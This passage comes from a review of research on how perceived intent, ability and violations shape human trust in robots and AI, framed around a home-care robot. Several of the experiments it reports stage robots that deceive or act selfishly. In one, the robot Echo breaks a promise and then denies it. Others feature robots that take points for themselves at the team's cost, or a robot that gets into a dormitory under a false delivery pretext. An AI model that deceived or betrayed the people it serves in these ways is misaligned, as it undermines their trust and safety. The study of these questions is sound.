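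The timing of the questions matters too. In *Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots* (2022), people rated their trust in the robot from a still picture and again after meeting it. The first rating is a useful baseline, but it can only reflect the robot's appearance and what people already believe about robots. Asking about kindness before people meet the robot may also make them look for it when they do.

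People's ratings of a robot after using it can reflect how well things went for them. Gurney and colleagues analysed a simulated mission in which a robot advised people whether to put on protective gear before entering a building. Each version of the robot gave everyone the same sequence of advice, so results within a version differed only because of people's own decisions. Among 199 participants, those who made more correct choices rated the robot as more benevolent. The researchers estimated that someone who got six more of the 24 choices right would rate its benevolence about 0.75 points higher on a seven-point scale. Similarly, a resident who has had a good week may credit her robot with concern it never showed.

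*Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026) warns that a single rating at the end can also miss changes along the way. Malle and Ullman have a ten-item short form for repeated use, which makes people less likely to tick the same boxes each time without thinking.

### A set of measures for a small study

For a study with about 40 residents, the following set would keep perceived intent, perceived ability and reliance apart:

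| When | Measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | "What is this robot for, and who benefits from it?" | Records what people believe before the robot has done anything, without suggesting a motive |
| During use | Refusals, takeovers and covered cameras, each with the person's reason | Shows reliance and helps to separate doubts about ability from suspicion |
| After use, first | The same open question, then 12 pairs of predictions and preferences | Shows whether the belief changed and where people expect the robot to act against their wishes |
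| After use, last | The reliable, competent and benevolent subscales for the robot; the benevolence items again for the maker and deployer | Separates perceived skill from perceived goodwill, and the robot from the organisations behind it |
| After use, last | "Do you trust it to call for help if you fall?" and "Do you trust it to keep your recordings private?" | Measures trust in two specific acts |

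The subscales total 20 ratings, the same number as the full second version of the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust. They leave out the ethical and transparent items, so a researcher who suspects that residents feel deceived should add the transparent ones back. If the study must be comparable with earlier work on automation, it can include Jian's scale, with trust and distrust scored separately.

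A study of this size can detect only large differences between groups. If benevolence ratings vary as much as the scores for the human partner in the experiment on wait times (a standard deviation of 1.40), the difference between two groups of 20 has a margin of error of about 0.9 points. Comparing each resident's rating of the robot with her own rating of the agency will usually be more precise, because a resident who rates everything highly will rate both highly.

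## How much perceived intent changes trust and reliance

The woman could rate her robot's goodwill 1 out of 7 and still leave it running every night. To find out how much her suspicion matters, a researcher would have to change what people believe about a machine's aims without changing its ability, then see whether their trust and decisions change. Few experiments do all of this, and those that come close mostly use simulated drones, videos of guard robots, chatbots or puzzle games.

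### Handing control to a drone

In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019), Xie, Bodala and colleagues asked 400 people to play an online game with a simulated drone. The same software chose where the drone flew for everyone, but the researchers told half of the players that a robot was choosing and the other half that another player was.

In each round the drone could fly to one of two places. In the first task, which was a search, the places differed in weather and number of targets. Players said where they would send the drone and predicted where it would go and whether it would succeed. They then either let it decide or gave up points to choose for it. Afterwards they saw the result and rated the drone's ability, its risk tolerance and their overall trust in it. After five rounds of searching, they played three rounds each of mapping and firefighting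 without seeing results.

Each player met one of four versions of the drone. The capable versions always succeeded in clear weather, 83% of the time in rain and 66% of the time in thunderstorms. The incapable ones succeeded 66% of the time in clear weather and never in rain or storms. Both came in a cautious and a risk-seeking form. The software gave a result worth o points the score

U(o) = (1 − e^(−αo)) / α

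and chose the place with the higher expected score. The risk-seeking drone had α = −0.2, which makes large prizes count for disproportionately more. The cautious one had α = 0.8, so a large prize scored hardly more than a small one.

Suppose one place has five targets in clear weather and another has seven in a thunderstorm, each worth one point. A capable drone would average 5 points in the clear weather and 4.6 in the storm. The risk-seeking version still flies into the storm because it scores the storm at 10.1 and the clear weather at 8.6. The cautious version scores the storm at 0.8 and the clear weather at 1.2, so it stays out of the storm.

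Players noticed these differences. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the capable drones 0.52 for ability and the incapable ones 0.29. They rated the risk-seeking drones 0.66 for appetite for risk and the cautious ones 0.42.

Among the 200 players who thought they were dealing with a robot, beliefs about the drone's ability and intention both predicted reported trust, with coefficients of 0.42 and 0.18 respectively. Xie and colleagues use "intention" to mean the drone's perceived appetite for risk. A difference of 0.5 between two players' ratings of ability predicts a difference of 0.21 in their trust, compared with only 0.09 for the same difference in perceived appetite for risk.

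Surprisingly, players who thought the drone was more willing to take risks trusted it more, even though many of them preferred the safer option. The wording may explain this, because players rated whether the drone tried to find more targets by choosing the riskier option, and those who agreed might have been crediting it with effort.

### Whether the goals fit

Intention mattered much more when players decided whether to let the drone choose. The model for that decision is

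ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.36 + 0.94C − 1.80I − 2.35P + 3.99(P × I) + 2.46R

- p is the probability that the player lets the drone decide.
- C is the drone's perceived ability, from 0 to 1.
- I is its perceived appetite for risk, from 0 to 1.
- P is 1 if the player prefers the riskier option and 0 if the player prefers the safer one. (In the mapping task, it is 1 for players who prefer the more accurate map.)
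- R is the player's remaining trust, meaning how far it lies above or below what C and I predict.

Take a player who rates the drone's ability at 0.5 and whose remaining trust is zero. If she is cautious and thinks the drone is too (I = 0.2), the right-hand side is 1.36 + 0.47 − 0.36 = 1.47, which corresponds to a probability of 81%. The other combinations work the same way:

| Player | Drone seems cautious (I = 0.2) | Drone seems to seek risk (I = 0.8) |
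|---|---|---|
| Prefers the safer option | 81% | 60% |
| Prefers the riskier option | 48% | 77% |

The same belief about the drone's intent makes a cautious player more likely to take control and a risk-seeker more likely to give it up, because the effect depends on whether that perceived intent matches the player's own. Perceived ability has a smaller effect in this model. If I is 0.5 and perceived ability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the chance of delegation rises from 66% to 77% for the cautious player and from 57% to 70% for the risk-seeker.

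Xie and colleagues also compared the full model with versions that had parts removed. They used AIC, a score that is higher when a model fits worse and adds 2 for every term, so lower is better. Removing intention raised AIC by 84, and removing ability raised it by 39. A model that used only overall trust had an AIC 82 higher than the full model's.

The 84 and 39 are not directly comparable, because the model without intention seems to have lost three terms and the model without ability only two. The evidence is a second score, BIC, which adds about 7.6 per term for 2,000 decisions. It rose by only 67 without intention and 28 without ability, and the gaps between the two scores imply those numbers of terms. The three terms were probably perceived intention, the player's own preference and the interaction between them. If so, the 84 reflects the loss of everything the model contained about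 goals, including the player's own.

Players also rated the drone after each decision, and in the search task after seeing the result, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit what had just happened. The drone could be too bold or too timid, but players had no reason to suspect that it was working for anybody else. Their doubts about it were more like the daughter's worry that the home-care robot waits too long to call for help than the woman's fear of the insurer. The experiment shows that people care about a machine's priorities, but it does not measure the effect of suspected ill will.

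Players who believed that another person was flying the drone reported more trust and thought its decisions were more like their own, but they were not significantly more likely to delegate (p = 0.32). A company that looked only at the trust ratings would have expected them to delegate more.

### When caution looks like skill

At the end, players said which of the four versions they had met. Among those who thought they were dealing with a robot, 52.5% correctly identified the incapable, cautious drone and 22.5% mistook it for the capable, cautious one. Among those who thought they were dealing with a person, 25% identified it correctly and 52.5% mistook it for the capable, cautious one.

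As a possible explanation, Xie and colleagues suggest that a drone that stays out of storms seldom shows how badly it copes with them. They add that each player saw only one version of the drone and had nothing to compare it with. A home robot that carries only plastic cups could mislead people in the same way, because it will never break anything and its user may conclude that it has a steady grip. To check whether she has mistaken caution for skill, a tester should ask her to predict what would happen if the robot carried a full teapot.

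Players carried some of their beliefs from the search into the later tasks. Xie and colleagues measured how much each player's ratings changed between tasks, so a smaller change means more transfer. Ability ratings changed by 0.14 on average for mapping, which needed the same skill of flying in bad weather, and by 0.17 for firefighting, which needed a new skill. Intention ratings changed by 0.16 for firefighting, where the drone again had to choose between risk and safety, and by 0.22 for mapping, where it had to choose between coverage and accuracy.

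By these numbers, beliefs about intention transferred better to firefighting than to mapping. One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but this is probably a mistake, since it contradicts both the measure and the hypothesis it is meant to support. The differences are small. For intention, part of the difference may arise because a preference for accuracy is not the same as a preference for risk.

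### A partner that takes the better share

*A Social Cognition Perspective on Human–Computer Trust* (Kulms and Kopp, 2018) tested an intention closer to good or bad will in the usual sense. Eighty students played a puzzle game similar to Tetris with a computer partner. In each round, the student recommended one of two blocks to the computer and got the one the computer didn't take. An awkward block was worth 10 points and an easy one 5, and both players earned a bonus if they completed enough rows together.

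The unselfish computer followed every recommendation, while the selfish one always took the block worth 10 points. The computer also placed its blocks either as well or as badly as it could. This gave four kinds of partner, and each student played with one.

The students then had four tokens to divide between themselves and the computer. A token doubled in value if they gave it away, and they believed that the computer was making the same choice at the same time. Giving tokens therefore made sense only for someone who expected a fair return or wanted to be generous. Kulms and Kopp scored the gifts from 1 to 5 as a measure of trust:

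| Computer partner | Plays well | Plays badly |
|---|---|---|
| Unselfish | 4.00 | 2.45 |
| Selfish | 2.50 | 2.10 |

Selfishness lowered trust by 1.5 points when the computer played well, but had no significant effect when the computer played badly. Perhaps people care about a partner's intentions mainly when it is skilled enough to carry them out. An incompetent computer was useless to the students whether or not it took the better block. This pattern was only just significant in the token gifts, but was clearer in students' ratings of the computer's trustworthiness.

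Unselfishness raised the gifts by 0.94 on average, and this effect fell to 0.21 once Kulms and Kopp adjusted for how warm the students thought the computer was. They infer that perceived warmth links unselfish behaviour to trust. However, the students rated warmth after dividing the tokens, so someone who had kept them all had a reason to describe the computer as cold. The gifts may also reflect more than trust, since a student who had received the cheap block in every round might have kept the tokens in retaliation.

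Bad play also made the computer seem less warm, even when it was unselfish. Bad play made the joint bonus impossible, and some students may have suspected sabotage. *Intent-Handover* (2025) tested a less serious failure. Thirty people received objects from a robot that sometimes did not account for which part of the object they would need to hold. When this happened, they rated the robot as less competent (p < 0.001) and less reliable (p = 0.02) but not significantly less benevolent (p = 0.55), though the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect. Still, the two results together suggest that people may forgive clumsiness more readily when the consequences are minor.

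### What a security robot claims to want

Kulms and Kopp's students learned about the computer's intentions by losing points to it, but makers of real robots more often state an intention and hope that people believe it. Joseph Lyons and others tested this approach with a security robot in *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021). In a video, the robot checked three visitors' credentials, admitted those it could verify and sent the others back to a checkpoint. It used a non-lethal device on one visitor, who was working with the researchers. Each of the 320 participants saw either a reliable or an unreliable robot and read one of four accounts of its social intent.

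The robot's reliability affected both people's trust in it, meaning their willingness to be vulnerable to it, and its perceived trustworthiness, meaning their judgement of what it is like. Its stated intent affected perceived trustworthiness but not trust. *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review of research on people working with autonomous machines, also reports that people rated the robot's benevolence and integrity higher when its stated intent involved sacrificing itself than when it stated any other intent.

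*The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent* (Lyons, Jessup and Vo, 2024) describes a later experiment with 340 people in which stated intent did change trust. Participants trusted a security robot more when its intent was described as benevolent than when it was described as self-protective. The researchers also varied how much authority the robot had to make its own decisions, and found that stated intent may matter most when the robot has the discretion to act on it.

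This makes sense if people use intent to predict behaviour. A robot that must follow one fixed procedure will do the same thing whether its maker describes it as kind or selfish, but people have a reason to consider intent when a robot can choose between calling a guard and using its weapon. *Responsible (use of) AI* gives the example of a rescue robot that tells a victim it wants to help, then drives past because it has no authority to leave its programmed route. The victim would probably be angrier than if the robot had said nothing.

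The same applies to the home-care robot. If it calls the alarm centre after every fall, the woman gains little from hearing that it means well. She has much more reason to care about its aims if it can decide when to tell the agency that she is getting weaker. But the agency chooses between those settings. If a machine only embodies its designers' intentions, as Lee and See argue, participants who rated the security robot as more benevolent may have thought better of whoever programmed it.

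Participants watched or read about these robots without meeting them, and they were more willing to see them on military sites than in public places. A person at a checkpoint has more to fear from a mistake than these participants did, and it is unknown how much a robot's stated intention would change that person's behaviour. *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance* (2016) gives a reason to doubt that it would. It found that users helped a robot more when it told them what it could not do, but not when it told them what it intended to do.

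### One chatbot with three motives

A stated intention also has no effect on someone who does not believe it. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues, 2023), 310 people each talked for about 30 minutes with a chatbot that offered mental-health support. The researchers told one group that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about its users' well-being and a third that it would try to deceive them. The chatbots did not differ between the groups.

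MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports how many people accepted each description:

| What the researchers said about the chatbot | Accepted by |
|---|---|
| It cares about you | 88% |
| It has no motives | 79% |
| It is manipulative | 44% |

People who were told the system was caring also rated its advice more highly. The description of its motives changed how capable it seemed, even though its ability was the same.

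The low figure for manipulation suggests that many people judged the chatbot by what it said to them and saw nothing sinister. It also means that hearing a description can have a much smaller average effect than believing it. Suppose residents are told that their robot is manipulative, and those who believe this lower their trust by 2 points while the rest keep theirs the same. If 44% believe it, average trust falls by 0.88 points. A researcher who compares residents who heard the warning with those who did not would find this smaller drop and might conclude that perceived intent matters little.

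People who accept a warning may have been wary to begin with, so comparing believers with non-believers does not isolate the effect of belief. The researchers assigned the descriptions at random, but not the beliefs. Experiments on stated intent should therefore report both what participants read and what they believed afterwards.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also found a feedback loop. Users who expected a caring chatbot wrote to it more warmly, and it replied more warmly, which gave them another reason to think it caring. Users who expected manipulation wrote more negatively and received more negative replies, which confirmed their suspicion. The difference in tone grew as the conversations went on.

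Such a user misreads the evidence. She can learn something about the chatbot from a curt reply only if she allows for the message that prompted it. If the woman snaps "Go away, you're spying on me" and her robot answers coldly, she should ask how a caring robot running the same software would have answered that remark. Her daughter, who greets the robot cheerfully, may get friendlier replies every week and not understand her mother's complaints.

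This loop may have changed since the experiment. Half of the participants talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an older language model, and the others to a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s. The effects were stronger with GPT-3. Later models are more fluent, which could strengthen the loop, but developers also train them to stay polite when users are rude, which could weaken it. For robots, the loop would apply mainly to speech, because rudeness does not normally change where a robot drives.

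Research with a robot gives some reason for caution about how much descriptions can influence people. *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* tested whether the description people were given of an android changed how responsible they held it for morally ambiguous behaviour. The effects were limited, both when people saw the android through media and when they met it in person. Some people seemed to reject the description and prefer their own, perhaps because they feared technology. These studies measured responsibility, so they are not a replication of the chatbot experiment. A proper replication would use a current model and measure trust over weeks, because half an hour is too short to tell whether the loop continues or people eventually notice that the description was false.

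### Acting deliberately and being trusted

*Perceived Agency Changes Performance and Moral Trust in Robots* (Frazier, McCurry and colleagues, 2022) examines whether people trust a robot more when it seems to act deliberately, whatever its motive. Participants watched a short video of a robot that either behaved politely, joining the end of a queue or keeping its distance in a lift, or pushed into the queue or crowded another passenger. The analysis covered 122 participants, who rated how deliberate the behaviour seemed and completed the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust.

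Perceived agency correlated with trust in the robot's performance (r = 0.34) and with moral trust (r = 0.24). It was thus associated with about 12% of the variation in performance trust and 6% in moral trust. Frazier and colleagues pooled the two groups, and participants had rated the polite robot as more trustworthy, intentional and aware. The difference between the videos could therefore have produced some or all of these modest correlations.

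The rock-paper-scissors experiments suggest the opposite, since people saw more agency in a robot that changed its gesture to win. In the Battleship videos, cheating severely damaged trust. Someone who thinks a robot acted on purpose may trust it more or less, depending on what they think the purpose was. The woman would stop being suspicious of her robot if she came to see it as a mindless camera with no one behind it.

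The rudeness itself had a larger effect. On a scale from 0 to 7, moral trust averaged 5.07 for the polite robot and 3.25 for the rude one. Trust in the robot's performance also fell, from 5.71 to 4.61, even though pushing into a queue takes at least as much skill as joining the end of it.

### Opening the door to a robot

In all these experiments, people had little to lose. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment at two Harvard student dormitories where entry required a card and signs told residents not to let strangers follow them in. The researchers placed a small wheeled robot by the door, and a hidden operator made it ask passers-by, "Would you let me in?" The students learned only afterwards that they had been in an experiment. Across 72 trials, 108 people took part.

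| What the robot asked for | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| To leave the building | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| To enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| To enter, while apparently delivering cookies | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

For the deliveries, the robot carried a box of cookies branded "Robot Grub", a made-up company, and said it was making a delivery. People who were alone let this robot in 76% of the time, compared with 19% for the plain robot. Several people who met the plain robot said afterwards that they could not tell what it was for, a reason nobody gave when it carried cookies.

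This is some of the best evidence that perceived purpose changes behaviour, because people were acting in their own building and the robot's abilities stayed the same. Besides supplying a purpose, though, the disguise offered a familiar brand of cookies and implied that a customer was waiting inside. The study also shows how easily a stranger can create a false belief about purpose. The robot was no safer with the box on top, and its camera was still sending video to the operator.

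Suspicion had much less effect than the cookies. In 15 trials somebody mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of these they helped it anyway. People helped in 29 of the other 57 trials. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.078), so it does not show that fear of a bomb made people more helpful. The interviews may also have exaggerated the difference. The researchers asked people who had helped what concerns they had, but asked people who had refused why they refused, so a student who refused because she was in a hurry had less reason to mention a bomb.

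The result still shows that people can suspect a robot of carrying a bomb and open the door for it anyway. Perhaps they thought a bomb was too unlikely to act on. Booth and colleagues suggest that some may have assumed security staff would deal with the danger, that people in groups may have suppressed their doubts, and that others may have thought it rude to refuse. One student who helped the delivery robot admitted that she only wanted to share the video on Snapchat.

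Booth and colleagues call every successful entry overtrust, which they define as a belief that the robot will neither deceive people nor put them at risk. But a student who says "it could be a bomb" and then holds the door is complying with the robot without trusting it in this sense. People who said they trusted autonomous systems more were also more likely to help (r = 0.38), though reported trust left much of their behaviour unexplained. Whether they thought a person was steering the robot made no significant difference.

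### When people rely on a robot they suspect

Many people also rank intent below ability when they need a job done. In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024), most participants chose capability as the most important element of trust, ahead of predictability and integrity. One reason was that they needed the machine for tasks they could not or would not do themselves. Those who chose integrity worried that a robot's goals might conflict with people's.

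*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a classic view of delegation in which people compare their trust in a machine with their confidence in themselves. Someone with little self-confidence may hand over a task even though her trust in the machine is low. This would fit the survey results in *When To Seek Help* (2024), where people sometimes relied on a robot they did not trust, and their reliance varied more when trust was low than when it was high.

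The woman's choice also depends on her alternatives. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.2 chance that she will fall this year and be unable to get up, and that the robot would raise the alarm in 90% of such cases. She values being rescued at 100 and counts the insurer receiving her recordings as a loss of 15. If nobody else would find her, the robot is worth 0.2 × 0.9 × 100 = 18 to her. This is more than 15, so she should keep it on even if she is certain that it sends her recordings to the insurer.

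Now suppose the night carers come back and would find her after 70% of such falls without the robot. If the robot raises the alarm after 90% of the rest, it adds only 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 100 = 5.4. She should switch it off if she thinks the chance that it informs on her is above 5.4/15, or 0.36. Her opinion of the robot has not changed, but it can now affect whether she leaves it on.

An agency that has cancelled night visits learns very little about trust from the number of robots still running. It would learn more by offering residents an alarm button without a camera and counting how many switch to it.

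## Diagnosing and repairing a loss of trust

One evening the woman slips in her kitchen. The robot is in the room, but it takes ten minutes to call the alarm centre. The next day she hangs a tea towel over its camera and asks the agency for an alarm button. The agency can tell that she trusts the robot less, but it doesn't know what she thinks the robot was doing for those ten minutes.

The late call is a *trust violation*, an event that gives a person reason to trust the robot less. *Trust repair* is anything the robot, its maker or its owner then does to restore that trust. Kox (2025) argues in *Maintaining Human-AI Trust* that the aim is calibrated trust rather than as much trust as possible. If the robot can't see behind the kitchen table, the woman should trust it less there, and a soothing message that restored her old confidence would put her at risk.

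### Error, choice or bad faith

The delay has at least three possible explanations. Perhaps it was an error, because the table hid her and the robot didn't detect the fall until she had dragged herself into view. Perhaps the maker programmed the robot to wait ten minutes, expecting most people to get up by themselves and not want strangers at the door. That would be a deliberate choice, and it left her on the floor for ten minutes. Or perhaps the agency lengthened the wait to save on call-out fees while promising residents that the robot calls for help at once. That would be bad faith, because the agency misled her about whose interests the robot was serving.

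Researchers disagree about when a choice that harms someone's interests counts as bad faith. Kox and colleagues quote Esterwood and Robert's view that a violation of benevolence involves some malice or ill will, but they reject it. A robot that puts a team's mission ahead of one member's safety isn't acting in that person's interest, but that doesn't mean anyone wishes that person harm. The distinction affects what the woman can do next. She could ask a well-meaning maker for a shorter wait, but if an agency has lied to her, she has little reason to believe its new promises.

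What she says and does gives some indication of what she believes:

| She thinks it was | She might say | She might do |
|---|---|---|
| An error | "It didn't see me." | Test the robot, ask for a repair, carry a second alarm |
| A choice that cost her | "It should have called, even if I might have got up." | Ask for a shorter wait, overrule the robot when she would decide differently |
| Bad faith | "They told me it would call at once." | Cover the camera, withhold information, retaliate, doubt any apology |

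These signs overlap, because setting a second alarm makes sense whatever she believes. An interviewer also has to ask whose error, choice or deceit she has in mind. People readily see a motive in a robot that cheats them, but they mostly blame the owner when a robot secretly films a guest.

### A robot that breaks a promise

Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, in *I Don't Believe You* (2019), staged a breach of trust that could look like a mistake or a deliberate betrayal. Eighty-two people each played ten rounds of a shooting game against a small humanoid robot called Echo. Players earned points by hitting asteroids, and occasionally one player received a power-up that could blast every asteroid on the screen or freeze the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds. Before the third round, Echo promised not to freeze the participant's spaceship, but it did so during that round.

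With about half of the participants, Echo exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button. With the others, it cheered. After the round it either apologised or denied having pushed the button. In the next round the participant received a power-up and could freeze Echo in return:

| What Echo did | Participants who froze it in return | Trust afterwards (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed a slip, then apologised | 14.3% (3 of 21) | 3.54 |
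| Claimed a slip, then denied it | 28.6% (6 of 21) | 2.73 |
| Cheered, then apologised | 30.0% (6 of 20) | 2.88 |
| Cheered, then denied it | 60.0% (12 of 20) | Above 2.88, but not significantly |

Freezing Echo earned participants about 58 points on average, compared with 90 for blasting the asteroids. Many of those who froze Echo at the first opportunity said they had wanted to get even, although most participants also mentioned strategy, whatever they chose. An error gives people a reason to protect themselves, but giving up points to hurt the robot makes more sense if they think the robot deserved it.

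Participants' answers were harder to interpret. Those who heard Echo claim it had made a mistake and apologise still tended to agree that it had lied to them, averaging 5.05 on a seven-point scale. The average was the same among those who saw Echo cheer and then deny everything, although that robot had told an obvious falsehood as well as breaking its promise. It was highest, at 6.50, when Echo cheered and then apologised. Someone who says "it lied to me" may therefore mean only that the robot broke its promise, so an interviewer should ask whether she thinks it did so on purpose.

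Retaliation was also short-lived. By the participants' second power-up, two rounds later, retaliation no longer differed significantly between those who had seen Echo cheer and those who had heard it claim to have made a mistake.

A lack of retaliation doesn't prove that someone has forgiven the robot. Twenty participants felt that they had promised Echo in return not to freeze it, and 18 of them never froze it, compared with 32 of the other 62. They may have been keeping their own word. They also reported more trust in Echo than the others did, and Sebo and colleagues suggest that they may have been more trusting to begin with.

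### Equal damage with different motives

Cheering is unpleasant in itself, so some of Sebo and colleagues' participants may have punished Echo for gloating. Khavas and others compare motives more directly with the search game, in which people accept or refuse a robot's score without seeing it. In *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment*, a gold star adds 100 points to the team score, which the robot shares with its human partner. A red circle subtracts 100 from the team score and earns the robot nothing. A pink triangle also subtracts 100 from the team score, but adds 100 to the robot's own score.

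In a 2024 online experiment with 100 participants, Khavas and colleagues compared a robot that collected circles with one that collected triangles. Both did the team the same damage, but only the robot that collected triangles gained by it. They reported that this moral violation reduced trust more than the performance violation of collecting circles.

Some of the extra loss of trust could come from a sensible prediction rather than moral disapproval. A clumsy robot may pick up a star next time by luck or after practice, whereas a robot that wants points for itself has a reason to keep taking triangles. The woman could reason the same way about the robot in her kitchen. If the robot failed to see her, moving the table may solve the problem, but an agency that profits from late calls will still profit from them next month.

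### One explosion, two explanations

Khavas and colleagues let participants infer a motive from the scores. Kox and colleagues instead kept the event the same and varied the robot's account of it. Forty-four students, mostly Dutch, played a scout on two simulated military missions. A partner that could detect explosives walked ahead and told them where to go. For 22 students the partner was a virtual soldier, and for the other 22 it was a four-legged virtual robot. An experimenter in the next room controlled both, but the students with the robot believed it acted on its own.

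Partway through each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead without hurting anybody. The partner later explained why. On one mission it said that it had failed to advise the student correctly because its sensor was too weak. On the other it said that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Both explanations acknowledged that the student had been in danger, and the researchers varied which came first. The students rated their partner from 1 to 5:

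| Explanation and rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

After the partner admitted an error, all three ratings rose significantly. Benevolence and integrity nearly returned to their starting levels, but ability stayed a full point lower. After the partner said it had made a choice, only ability rose significantly. Integrity hardly changed, and benevolence fell another half point. The students also liked the partner less when it had chosen the risk.

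The soldier and the robot received almost the same ratings. After the final explanation, both averaged 3.8 for benevolence if they had blamed the sensor and 2.7 if they had chosen speed. But each group had only 22 students, so a single comparison between the soldier and the robot has a margin of error of about 0.6 points. The soldier was also only a figure on a screen that the students couldn't talk to.

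Every student heard an explanation, so some of the recovery may have come from walking on for a few minutes without another explosion. The two explanations gave different causes, but only the one about the sensor also included the words "I failed", which Kox and colleagues think may have worked as an apology. A researcher could separate the effect of the apology from that of the cause by adding a version in which the partner says that it chose speed and that this was wrong.

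The scout couldn't leave the partner or disobey it, so the experiment doesn't show whether a loss of perceived benevolence changes reliance. The explanation made no significant difference to the students' ratings of whether they would take the partner on another mission. Trained soldiers might also accept a risk for the mission more readily than students do.

### Experiments that point the other way

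In Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues' *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* (2022), 44 people had real money at stake. In each of five rounds they lent between $1 and $13 to a partner, either a person or a small humanoid robot. The partner collected boxes in a virtual maze and sent back a share of the earnings. In the third and fourth rounds it returned too little, for one of three reasons:

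- It had run into buildings and searched where there were no boxes (a violation of ability).
- It had sent back less than it promised, for no apparent reason (integrity).
- It had mostly collected red boxes, which earned money only for itself (benevolence).

The participants got the same amount back in each case. Poor performance reduced ratings of the partner's ability more than the other two violations did. Ratings of benevolence and integrity fell after every violation, and the reason for the violation made no significant difference to those ratings or to how much people lent. Participants did not rate the robot differently from the human overall, but they risked more money on the robot after the violations.

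The companion study, *Affective Responses to Trust Violations in a Human-Autonomy Teaming Context* (Alarcon, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), did find that people's positive feelings fell more when a robot performed badly than when a person did. When the partner violated integrity or benevolence, positive feelings fell more if the partner was human. Poor performance also affected negative feelings more strongly than violations of integrity did.

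This fits the conclusion of Hidalgo and colleagues' *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021) that people generally judge machines by outcomes rather than intentions. Kox and colleagues describe a related finding from an experiment in which a human or a robot could pull a lever to make a runaway trolley kill one person instead of several. People blamed the human for pulling the lever, but the robot for not pulling it. They seem to have expected the robot to minimise deaths but allowed the human to weigh other considerations.

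If Hidalgo and colleagues are right about trust as well as moral judgement, the woman should care mainly that help came late. But in Kox and colleagues' experiment, the robot's explanation changed its perceived benevolence by 1.1 points, even though the outcome was the same on both missions.

### Why the results conflict

Much of the conflict may come from what participants knew about the cause. Just after the explosion, before any explanation, the students in Kox and colleagues' study lowered their ratings of ability by about 1.7 points and of benevolence by about 0.8, much as Alarcon and colleagues' participants did with a clumsy partner. Benevolence ratings followed a different pattern only after the partner explained itself.

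Nobody explained the robot's behaviour in the maze game, so some participants in the integrity and benevolence groups may have taken it for an error. A participant whose robot returned too little could think it had miscalculated, and one whose robot collected red boxes could think it couldn't tell the colours apart. Sebo and colleagues' participants had much less reason to suspect an error when Echo cheered.

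People also needed different things from a partner in each task. A lender in the maze game mainly needs a partner who collects boxes, and Alarcon and colleagues suggest that performance may dominate trust there. The scout needs a partner who won't lead her into an explosive to save time. A woman who lives with a robot that films her depends on its owner's goodwill far more than the lender depends on a partner's, so her position is probably closer to the scout's.

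Differences in measurement explain some of the disagreement with Hidalgo and colleagues. Judging whether an act was permissible is different from rating a partner who has just put you in danger. A person can think a robot was right to save time and still not want to walk behind it. Ratings and behaviour also diverged in Echo's game, where the participants who retaliated most did not report significantly less trust than the other groups. George Mason University describes a collaboration that used brain activity, hormones, questionnaires and behaviour to track trust during live meetings with a robot, on the view that no single measurement captures it.

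People may also find a selfish robot implausible. Alarcon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that keeps money might have confused their participants, because a robot has no use for money. Kox and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the robot the motive of finishing the mission on time, which a military designer might plausibly program. But implausibility can't be the whole explanation, since Khavas and colleagues' participants lost more trust in a robot that collected points it had no use for. Perhaps wanting points seems normal in a game.

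The maze experiment was also small, as Alarcon and colleagues acknowledge, with about 14 people for each kind of violation. If their ratings varied as much as those of Kox and colleagues' students, the difference between two kinds would have a margin of error of about 0.8 points. The experiment would probably have detected a gap as large as the 1.1 points found after the two explanations, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. Its use of real money is a strength, because participants in the other studies had little to lose.

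Together, these experiments suggest that people who know nothing about the cause of a robot's failure tend to see it as incompetence, and that clear evidence of a motive can change this. The students saw a weak sensor, but the woman already thought before her fall that the robot was working for the insurer, so she may have seen bad faith instead.

### What can restore trust

Research on people suggests that the best way to repair trust depends on why it was lost. Sebo and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and others (2004) in which participants watched interviews with an accountant accused of filing a client's taxes incorrectly. They trusted her more if she apologised than if she denied the accusation when she was accused of not knowing the tax code, but the reverse was true when she was accused of doing it on purpose.

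The usual explanation is that one failure is weaker evidence about someone's skill than one betrayal is about their character. Bayes' rule shows why this could be reasonable. Suppose a poor fall detector misses half of all falls and a good one misses a tenth. A missed fall is then five times as likely with the poor detector. But a detected fall is 1.8 times as likely with the good one, so three detections more than offset the miss.

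Suppose a dishonest agency breaks 10% of its promises and an honest one breaks 0.2%. A broken promise is then 50 times as likely from the dishonest agency. But the dishonest agency still keeps 90% of its promises, so each kept promise is only 1.11 times as likely from the honest one, and an agency that broke one promise would need to keep 38 to make up for it. An agency that apologizes for deceit admits that it broke the promise, which a denial would leave in some doubt.

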